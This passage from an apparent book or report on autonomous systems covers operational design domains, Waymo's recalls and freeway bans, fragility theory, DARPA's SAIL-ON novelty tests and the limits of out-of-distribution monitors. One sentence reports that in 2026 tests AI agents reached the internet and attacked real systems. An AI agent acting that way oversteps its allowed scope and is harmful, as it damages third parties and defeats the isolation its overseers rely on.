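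The 2020 paper extends the method to changes. The assessor states how confident she is about the relation between the failure rates before and after a change, for instance that a new version is no worse than the old one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach in which a company introduces its vehicles in stages. Safe driving in each stage supports a claim about a limited period ahead, which contains the risk while there is still little evidence.

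*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the idea to a vehicle that stays in the same city while the season changes. Evidence from autumn and winter doesn't automatically represent spring and summer, when the mix of hazards is different. But if an assessor has good reasons to believe that the chance of failure per scenario is no higher in the new season, the method lets her reuse part of the winter evidence and collect less in spring. The university's assessor could argue this way about ice and early darkness, which are both less of a problem by April. Her argument would be harder to defend if the hire company also puts its scooters back beside the library in April.

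## What is lost when the world is closed?

Good data can make a closed model more accurate, but closing the model still has drawbacks. The vehicle cannot take trips outside its ODD. It may also crash or block a road in situations that its designers neither planned for nor thought to exclude.

### Refused trips

The campus shuttle runs from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. If snow or ice keeps it in the depot on 15 days a year (an invented figure), it runs for 4,200 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 48%. The share of trips it can serve is probably much higher, because few people cross a campus overnight.

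Each added condition can reduce the share of time the system can operate. Suppose the designers set five conditions on weather, light and traffic, and each holds 90% of the time. All five hold together 59% of the time if they are independent, but the figure could be from 50% to 90% if they are not. Outdoors, bad conditions often coincide, since a winter morning may be dark, wet and foggy at once. This overlap reduces the total time lost but concentrates it in the weeks when people would most like a ride.

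The few cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver looks away have had much narrower domains. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan in 2021, for use in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, which it offered for the country's whole motorway network of about 13,200 km. Those motorways make up less than 2% of the length of Germany's public roads but carry about a third of the traffic. However, Drive Pilot originally worked only in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 km/h, with another vehicle ahead. Motorway traffic usually moves about twice as fast, so owners could use the system mainly in jams.

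Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. In January 2026 the newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the revised S-Class would go on sale without Drive Pilot, because demand was modest and the system was expensive to make. The system switches off in the rain, which probably discouraged some buyers, but the modest demand doesn't prove that the domain was too narrow, because the option also cost several thousand euros.

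Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, widened its domain and then had to narrow it again. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained that the cars took longer to cross the city than ordinary taxis. The cars began using California's freeways in November 2025. A year later, Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

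Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026 and began to resume it on 25 June, according to its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), though some press reports put the return in July. Those 37 days were about a tenth of the California service's first year. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways everywhere else. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing freeways can change the cars' routes, the length of rides and how their cost compares with Uber or Lyft.

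Excluding one type of road can affect many trips, because every part of a route must be inside the domain. If a random 5% of streets were outside it, only 36% of trips along 20 streets would avoid them all. Real exclusions cluster and cars can make detours, so the loss is usually smaller, but the share of roads inside the domain can still overstate the share of trips a car can complete.

### Why a good fit can be fragile

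Refusing trips protects people only if the designers know what to refuse. A brittle system works well up to some boundary and fails abruptly beyond it. There are three theories of why closed designs tend to be brittle, and they differ a good deal in how much has been proved.

The oldest comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he considered a regulator, the part of a system that tries to keep the outcome steady. Suppose that it faces D possible disturbances and has R responses, and that any one response produces a different outcome for each disturbance. However the regulator matches responses to disturbances, it has to use at least one response for D/R disturbances or more. Those all lead to different outcomes, so

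number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

A regulator with five responses to 40 disturbances can't hold the system to fewer than eight outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". A closed model tightens this limit. If the shuttle's software sorts every road user into one of five kinds and reacts only to the kind, the shuttle has at most five different reactions, even if its brakes and steering allow thousands.

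The proof is sound, but it relies on the strong assumption that every disturbance needs separate treatment. Ashby also dealt with the case in which one response can give the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, which lowers the minimum to D/(kR). If stopping works equally well for all 40, *k* is 40 and the minimum is below one, so the law rules out nothing. People sometimes cite Ashby for the claim that a machine on a street must be as varied as the street. That is an analogy, because nobody can count a street's disturbances, and one good response may deal with many of them.

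In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle showed how careful design can create fragility. In one of their models, a designer plants trees on a grid. A spark that lands on a tree burns every tree connected to it, so the designer leaves some squares empty as firebreaks. If most sparks fall near one corner, the best design has many firebreaks there and large unbroken stands of trees elsewhere. Carlson and Doyle describe such designs as robust yet fragile. The forest loses little to the usual fires, but a spark in one of the distant stands destroys a large area, and average losses rise steeply if the pattern of sparks changes after planting.

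They also studied a designer who divides a limited resource among several hazards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hazard A occurs 81 times a year and hazard B once. The designer has 10 units of protection, and each event causes a loss of 1/r if she has spent r units on that hazard. She wants to choose *r* for hazard A so as to minimise

81/r + 1/(10 − r)

The minimum is where 81/r² = 1/(10 − r)², which gives nine units for A and one for B. The table compares this choice with an equal split.

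| Yearly frequency | Loss with 9 and 1 | Loss with 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 81 times, B once (as expected) | 10 | 16.4 |
| A once, B 81 times (reversed) | 81.1 | 16.4 |

The optimised design is clearly better in the world its designer expected, but about five times worse in the reversed one. It would give no protection against a hazard missing from her list.

Carlson and Doyle established these results for their models. They did not prove that every optimised system is fragile, and their comparisons with aircraft, living cells and the internet are informed analogies. Whether the result applies to another system depends on whether protecting it against one hazard takes resources away from protecting it against another. Better brakes help the shuttle stop for almost any obstacle. Tuning its camera network to recognise ordinary pedestrians better might make it worse at recognising unusual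 shapes, a trade-off much closer to the one in the forest model.

David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and machines cope with emergencies, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch its capacity when a surprise pushes it to its limits. For example, a hospital emergency department might call in staff and open another ward before it runs out of beds. A system without this ability becomes saturated, meaning demands keep arriving after it has used up its means of responding.

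Woods's 2018 paper on the theory presents ten "proto-theorems" based on two assumptions, that resources are finite and that change never stops. The name is fair, because the assumptions make it plausible that every system has limits and will eventually reach them, but Woods relies on verbal arguments and cases rather than a formal proof. He also gives no formula for how much spare capacity is enough. His concepts are still useful for describing failures, including one in San Francisco where each surprise was fairly easy to handle but there were too many of them.

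### What the models lacked

The table sorts recent failures by what the vehicle's model seems to have lacked. Some of this is guesswork, because companies describe what their cars did in more detail than the software behind it.

| Case | What seems to have been missing | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, March 2018 | A pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing | Uber stopped testing on public roads |
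| San Francisco, December 2025 | Many cars needing help at the same time | Waymo suspended service in the city |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | An adequate response to water the car had detected | Waymo narrowed the domain |
| Freeway work zones, April and May 2026 | A reliable way to recognise that a road was closed and to act on it | Waymo narrowed the domain |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Much the same | The DMV and Waymo narrowed the domain |
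| Police hand signals, May 2026 | An order that stays in force when the officer is out of sight | Waymo later updated the software |

In one of the two crashes that Robbins cites, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was ample time to stop. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

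The Board also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. Pedestrians were on the list, but the software didn't account for them crossing away from a marked crossing. In the terms of the red-mug example, this was an unlisted fact about a listed thing. But the Board gave the probable cause as the human safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The gap in the model was therefore only part of the explanation, though an attentive operator would have been compensating for it.

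The flood case was different because the model did contain the hazard. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles. The model seems to have paired floodwater with the wrong action, so a longer list of hazards would not have helped.

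As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the domain on the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places where a fast road might flood. NHTSA still marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report describing the final remedy. Distinguishing the interim remedy from a final one is sensible, because keeping a car away from floods doesn't make it less likely to drive into one it meets. Waymo also suspended service in San Antonio, where the car had entered the water. Transport Topics reported that the cars later returned to the roads there before they carried customers again.

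The restriction may have been too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. A weather limit depends on someone predicting which streets will flood, so setting the boundary of the domain also requires a model, which can be wrong.

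Work zones are hard for autonomous cars because a road can close while its shape stays the same. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said in its filing with NHTSA that the cars had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

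Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents. The filing's figures also add up to 13, but Waymo took unspecified "other events" into account as well, so there may have been more. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days. Identical cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so a gap in the model can produce several incidents before anyone has time to react.

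Waymo's updated software recognised work zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Every driverless vehicle in the fleet had the update by 29 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The DMV stressed that the November incidents followed both corrective actions and an earlier restriction. In the calculation in the previous section, Koopman assumed that a company fixes each kind of surprise once it has seen it, but this kind was well known and Waymo's fix was at best partial.

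The DMV's ban also cites a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them. Hogan calls it a rolling road block in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A map can't show this kind of closure, because it moves with the police cars and ends when they leave.

Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police hand signals. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem, so it again took the cars off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but the hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car had followed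 an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop, and that it moved off when passing traffic blocked its view and the junction looked clear.

If that account is accurate, the car's model probably had no way to keep track of an officer's instruction. In a Markov decision process like the one behind the aircraft advisories, the present state has to include whatever still matters from the past. A camera can record that an officer is signalling, but the instruction to wait has to stay in the model after the officer is out of sight. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo's recall for similar behaviour, in which cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again before it had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

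Another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, involved a simpler gap. It followed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. A chain across an entrance is small and has a large empty space around it, so software that looks for solid obstacles could easily treat the entrance as open.

In San Francisco, no single car faced anything very unusual. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars got through, but others stopped in the road. eWeek's explanation is that the cars couldn't drive without working signals. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo, so many requests came in at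 once that a backlog formed, and cars had to wait. This is the company's own explanation, but it fits the fact that only some cars stopped.

A model of one car would not reveal this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and each needs help 0.1% of the time. On average, one car is waiting for help. If a power cut raises the share to 20%, 200 cars are waiting. Six hours of that in a year would raise the yearly average only from 1 to 1.14, so a planner looking at averages would see almost no need for extra staff. This is saturation in Woods's sense. The description of each junction may have been adequate, but the model left out how many other cars needed help at the same time.

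Software agents have similarly gone outside the environments assumed for them. In some 2026 tests, the testers believed they had isolated AI agents, but the environment was connected to the internet and the agents attacked real systems.

### Measuring the loss on purpose

Accidents show what a particular model lacked, but they are a poor way to measure brittleness, because nobody controls what changes or when. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the SAIL-ON programme from 2019 to 2023 to introduce surprises deliberately. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), which opens a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the programme.

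Ten teams built agents and six teams tested them. The interactive tasks included Monopoly, *Angry Birds*, versions of the video games *Minecraft* and *Doom*, and CartPole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Agents were also tested on recognising images and human activities, and on a separate military task. The testers hid the surprises from the builders, because a team that writes its own surprises will usually have prepared for them. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in the military domain and three others. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess.

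| What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting places |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player one of her own |
| Environment | Every third turn, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
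| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Only the changes to agents and actions could happen in real chess. The other six break the rules that made it safe to treat chess as closed.

A trial started with a series of ordinary games or images. At a point unknown to the agent, the testers introduced the novelty and kept it in place for the rest of the trial. They gave the same series to a baseline agent, a leading conventional program that could not adapt, and repeated the trial many times with the novelty introduced at different points. Typically both agents' scores fell. The baseline's score stayed low, while a successful adaptive agent's score recovered towards its old level and ideally exceeded it.

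Two ratios measure the recovery. Novelty reaction performance divides the adaptive agent's score after the change by the baseline's score before it. Performance task improvement compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = adaptive score / (adaptive score + baseline score)

In an invented example, the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 20% afterwards, while the adaptive agent wins 60% afterwards. The agent's reaction performance is 60/80 = 0.75, which means it wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. Its PTI is 60/(60 + 20), which is also 0.75. A PTI of 0.5 would mean that it did no better than the baseline after the change. The testers also calculated reaction performance for the first tenth of the games after the change, and PTI for both the first and the last tenth, to see how quickly the agent improved.

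PTI can make a poor agent look good. If the baseline wins 1% of its games and the adaptive agent wins 2%, the PTI is 0.67, although both agents lose almost every game. The measure of reaction performance would show the problem, since it would be only 0.025. Neither measure gives extra weight to the first game after the change, but on a road the first encounter with something new matters most. An agent that loses three games of Monopoly while it learns a new rule has adapted quickly, whereas three collisions while a shuttle learns what a scooter is would be unacceptable.

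Holder and colleagues report lessons from the three main evaluations rather than scores. Some agents kept working after a change without adapting, because their method didn't depend on what had changed. Agents didn't need to detect a novelty accurately to perform well after it, and describing it in words the testers could understand added little. For the shuttle, this suggests that a rule such as "stop for anything solid in the way" may be more useful than a sixth category for scooters, at least at 20 km/h.

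The adaptive agents often compared what they expected with what they observed. Mohan and colleagues' HYDRA makes a plan, watches for results that its model didn't predict, then looks for a change to the model that would explain them. If the pole on the cart fell faster than expected, for instance, such an agent might try a heavier pole or stronger gravity in its model and plan again. Loyall and colleagues' Coltrane likewise searches for the smallest change to its model that fits what it observed. Both can repair a closed model if the program can express the change needed.

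The special issue also includes NovPhy, a test that changes the physics in a version of *Angry Birds*. Agents had improved at handling the changes, but humans were still better. Xue's doctoral thesis, *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*, describes NovPhy and a method called NAPPING, which helped agents trained by trial and error adapt quickly to changes they had no prior information about. Ordinary trial-and-error training may need millions of attempts, more than an agent can make after an unexpected change.

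Even in a game with fixed rules, such as Go, an opponent can find positions that a system's training never covered. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it didn't play Go well by normal standards. It led KataGo into unusual positions, including large circular groups of stones, where KataGo made serious mistakes. A later study tried three defences, and newly trained attackers got past all of them.

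SAIL-ON's testers named eight types of surprise and built the generators that produced them. Holder and colleagues recognise the difficulty, since a truly open-world task is one that nobody has thought of yet. The programme therefore measured how well agents handle changes that the testers knew about but the agents' developers did not. This is a much harder test than an ordinary benchmark, but still easier than operating on a real street.

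### Fewer crashes inside the domain

These losses must be weighed against what closure makes possible. The aircraft advisories, lifts and driverless metros in earlier sections work because engineers could list the situations the machine would face, then design and test for them. Waymo has a good safety record within its domain, and it would probably have no driverless service today if it had waited for a car that could drive anywhere in any weather.

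In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The first figure has a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. At the rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 0.6 deaths from human driving over that distance, which is too short to compare fatal crashes alone. Waymo has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

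In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurance company Swiss Re counted liability claims instead of crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, the cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so this is useful evidence that the low crash figures don't come only from a favourable definition of a crash. But there were only two injury claims, both still open, and Waymo took part in both studies.

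Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, which removes the most obvious unfairness. Their human figures, however, include driving in weather that would have kept a Waymo car off the road. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car can be much safer than that average and still be worse than a careful driver at reading a police officer's gestures. The results also can't simply be extended to freeways, where speeds are higher and people may be working on foot behind a line of cones.

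A crash rate also omits most of what the DMV objected to. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 involved no collisions, so they would not change the rate. The DMV still considered the danger to workers serious enough for a ban. The rate also doesn't include cars that block a street during a power cut. The rate can also fall while total crashes rise. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per million miles was falling, but crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles.

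Excluding trips from a driverless car's domain reduces total injuries only if the car would have been more dangerous on those trips than whatever people use instead. Suppose that human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles, and that driverless cars have one on the 80% of miles inside their domain (both rates are invented). If people drive the other 20% themselves, the average is 1.8. If the driverless cars drove those miles too and had 10 crashes per million there, the average would rise to 2.8, but if they had three, it would fall to 1.4. The university faces the same choice about running the shuttle on foggy mornings, when students may cycle or get into a friend's car instead. It knows roughly how dangerous those alternatives are, but it has no figure for the shuttle because the shuttle has never run in fog.

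## Can a system tell that it has left its model, and what can it do then?

The university can set its policy for foggy mornings before the first trip, but fog may also arrive later, when the shuttle is halfway round the loop. The shuttle then needs a way to detect that its surroundings no longer fit its closed model. An excursion is an occasion when this mismatch occurs, and a fallback is whatever the shuttle does in response.

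### Checking conditions and scoring images

A monitor is software that checks for excursions while the system runs. The simpler kind is the ODD check. The shuttle's check might read the rain sensor, the speedometer and the date of the map, and raise an alarm if any value is outside its permitted range. Engineers can read such rules and test them one at a time, but the rules miss things that aren't listed, such as scooters.

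The other kind of monitor scores how much an input differs from the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, not to be confused with ODD. The monitor learns what familiar data look like and flags inputs that differ too much, so it doesn't need a list of strange things to look for.

The two boundaries don't coincide. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of software that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples for the software to learn it. The software may also fail to learn a sign that the images do contain, because of how its developers trained it.

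In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on a program that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. One monitor covered the operational design domain (ODD) by checking the aircraft's position and tilt against a permitted approach path. The ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor did not check this because the data did not record the weather. Only 64% of the training images in the public dataset fitted the approach path, so the researchers discarded the rest.

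Their scoring method measures the brightness, colour strength, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) of every training image. It then fits a smooth curve to the values of each property. The engineers choose a threshold, such as 1%, and cut off that share of extreme values, which leaves a normal range for each property. The computer measures the same four properties in each new image and raises an alarm if any of them is outside its range. A higher threshold would narrow the ranges, so the monitor would catch more strange images but also reject more ordinary ones.

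They also built a monitor that checks numbers inside the runway program's neural network, just before its output. It raises an alarm if these numbers fall outside the ranges they had when the network was right about training images.

The runway program made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. The table shows how many of those errors each monitor caught. The percentages follow from the published results.

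| Monitor | Errors caught | Correctly handled images rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Image score | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Network's internal numbers | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so 48% is only a small improvement. On their own, the ODD check and the image score did hardly better than chance, while the internal monitor did about twice as well as chance. The first two are meant to detect unusual conditions rather than errors, and Dario and colleagues chose simple methods to illustrate the idea. They still conclude that monitors like these reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

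The image score did better on deliberately damaged pictures. With moderate blur, the runway program failed on 42% of images, and the score flagged every image, including the 58% on which the program didn't fail. With a medium-strength blur resembling frosted glass, the score caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because that blur changed the four properties less.

A monitor can also combine evidence from successive moments. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds on CUSUM, a classical procedure that adds up small signs of change until the total crosses a threshold. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a random familiar one, where guessing gives 0.5. With advance information about what the changed data would look like, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.95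 and took 8.2 time steps on average to detect the change. Without that information, AUROC fell to 0.895 and detection took 12.4 steps, though the false alarm rate stayed stable. The figures for the unknown change are the relevant ones for an open environment. Assuming a step lasts a tenth of a second, the shuttle at 20 km/h would travel almost 7 metres before the alarm and need another 5 to stop.

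### Four alarms a day

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if excursions are rare. Judging from the shuttle's log, about 1 scene in 2,000 is of an unseen type. Suppose these are the excursions and, to use invented figures, a detector raises an alarm in 95% of them and in 1% of ordinary scenes. The expected results for 40,000 scenes are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
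| 20 excursions | 19 | 1 |
| 39,980 ordinary scenes | 400 | 39,580 |

Only 19 of the 419 alarms are real, or about 4.5%, and the detector misses one excursion in every 40,000 scenes. At 400 scenes a day, the shuttle would have about four alarms a day. About one alarm every five days would be real, and the detector would miss an excursion about every 100 days.

In general, if a share π of scenes are excursions, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

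share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Catching every excursion would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 ordinary scenes to about 1 in 2,100. They could do this by raising the score needed to trigger an alarm, but then they would miss more excursions.

The shuttle's invented detector also seems better than the one in the trajectory study. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of excursions at a false alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.895 catches about 29%. Catching 95%, as the shuttle's detector does, would require an AUROC of about 0.9975.

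The calculation treats a scene as one decision. If the detector instead judged ten camera images a second for 12 hours a day, a 1% false alarm rate per image would produce more than 4,000 false alarms a day. This is a good reason to combine evidence over time, but waiting for more images delays the alarm.

The number of alarms can be useful even if few of them are real. Suppose the hire company's scooters turn 1 scene in 20 into an excursion, and the detector still catches 95% of excursions. The shuttle would then have 23 alarms a day instead of four, and 83% would be real. Someone who checks the daily count would soon notice the increase. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several timescales, because some changes are sudden, like a lighting failure in a warehouse, and others are slow, like crops growing around a farm robot.

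The 95% detection rate is the least reliable number here. The designers can measure false alarms on ordinary days, but they can measure detection only on strange scenes they have collected or staged, which may be nothing like the next one the system encounters.

### Why the familiar isn't enough

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method could avoid this problem. The method learns only from familiar examples and must choose a detector from some family, such as all neural networks of a certain design. They call the task learnable if, with enough examples, the method's average error gets as close as we like to the lowest error of any detector in the family. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

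If those combinations are unrestricted, the task is not learnable, except for a trivial family whose members all flag the same inputs. This is because familiar and novel things can look identical. Suppose a hedge hides everything below the waist, so the camera records the same head and shoulders for a pedestrian and a scooter rider. The detector should let the image pass if scooters are rare and raise an alarm if they are common. But a training set without scooters, like the shuttle's log from before the hire company arrived, can't show whether they are rare or common.

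Ruling out such overlaps doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues prove a second negative result for data that never overlap, under three conditions. The first is that the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which means its flexibility is limited. The second is that, for every possible input, at least one detector in the family would flag it. The third is that there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family may accept as familiar. They consider the second condition mild, and many common designs meet it. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUC, the same measure as AUROC, so switching to that measure doesn't avoid the problem.

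Some cases remain learnable. For a standard type of neural network, and familiar and unfamiliar data that never overlap, the task is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because they have finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values. But a picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so the result is of little practical use to an engineer. A more useful learnable case is when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

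Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough for learnability in general, even with any detector allowed and no fixed limit on the number of examples. But they show that a guaranteed gap is enough. If every novel input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject everything else. This detector never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the spread of the familiar data also has a known limit, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

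The difficult part is detecting the gap. A horse on the campus loop probably looks very different from anything in the shuttle's training images, but a scooter rider looks much like a pedestrian apart from the scooter. The theorems show that a guarantee requires an assumption about what novel things will look like, and designers can't confirm that assumption with data that contain no novel things. The theorems don't show that detectors fail in practice.

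### Familiar parts and shared blind spots

A system can leave its model without meeting anything unfamiliar. In Koopman's example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if she wants to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until he turns the sign to "slow". The two scenes may look almost the same, so a novelty score is unlikely to prompt the car to ask for help. Useful clues include a bright work vest and whether the pole rests on the road surface.

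Koopman also notes that an untrained case may lie between familiar ones. A vehicle trained on dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as either. The four-property method would probably miss this too, because it checks each property separately and accepts anything between the extremes. A monitor could score combinations instead, but most new combinations are harmless. The shuttle's 12 attributes allow 16.8 million combinations, and a log of 80,000 observations can contain at most 0.5% of them.

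A monitor may also fail together with the software it monitors. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a filter, which uses the model's own features to detect unfamiliar inputs, from a wrapper, a secondary algorithm around the model. A filter needs less computing, but its performance depends heavily on the model's. With the heaviest random noise in Dario and colleagues' tests, the runway program failed on 82% of images, and the monitor that used the program's internal numbers caught only 6% of those failures. The image score, which didn't use the network, caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image.

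Separate software doesn't help if both programs learned from the same faulty data. Suppose the shuttle's software has logged hundreds of scooter riders as pedestrians, and the designers train a new detector on that log. The detector will treat scooter riders as familiar, so it won't raise an alarm when the shuttle predicts their paths wrongly.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* separates two problems that an alarm may not distinguish. A system may have left its operating envelope, the conditions in which it can work properly, or its model may misdescribe that envelope. For example, the shuttle's brakes may wear until it needs 8 metres instead of 5 to stop from 20 km/h. On a dry day on the usual loop, every camera image may still look normal, but the model is wrong about the shuttle itself. The paper argues that neither out-of-distribution detection nor ordinary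 runtime monitoring was designed to detect this kind of error.

The assumption monitors that Poddey and colleagues recommend are better suited to it because they can compare the model's predictions with what happened. The table gives rough judgements of what each method would detect.

| What has happened | ODD check | Image score | Prediction compared with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Alarm, if the shuttle measures visibility | Probably an alarm | Perhaps nothing |
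| Worn brakes | Nothing | Nothing | Alarm at the next firm stop |
| Scooter rider recorded as a pedestrian | Nothing | Perhaps an alarm | Alarm if the rider is too fast |
| Stop sign in a worker's hand | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing until he turns it |

Comparing predictions with results reveals a problem only after something has gone wrong. The designers can reduce this drawback for the brakes by testing them in the depot every morning, but they can't arrange a test like that for a road worker. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal similar to the brake test, in which vehicles occasionally perform manoeuvres to check what they can still do.

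### Slowing down, stopping and handing over

A monitor can establish that the brakes are weak, but it can't determine the right response. The designers have to choose whether the shuttle should brake earlier, drive only in easier conditions or stop altogether, and then verify that choice.

The mildest response is to carry on with reduced performance. Nolte and colleagues describe a proposal for a restricted operational domain, a temporary, smaller ODD that depends on the vehicle's current condition. With a dirty camera, for instance, the shuttle might be limited to 10 km/h, which would cut its stopping distance from 5 metres to about 1.25. They want a vehicle to be able to adapt its decisions in this way, but such decisions can take seconds, so they suggest that it may also need a separate, much faster-reacting fallback layer for critical errors.

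Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, imagine a system that, after detecting something new, would go to a safe state, fetch suitable software from an online store and extend its own ODD. They describe their design as partly speculative. If the system were a vehicle, someone would still have to show that the extended system was safe before it drove on.

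If operating at reduced performance isn't enough, the usual fallback is to stop in a minimal risk condition, a state in which the remaining risk is as low as the vehicle can make it, though that risk may still be high. To reach that state, the vehicle needs working brakes, and often steering and a view of the roadside.

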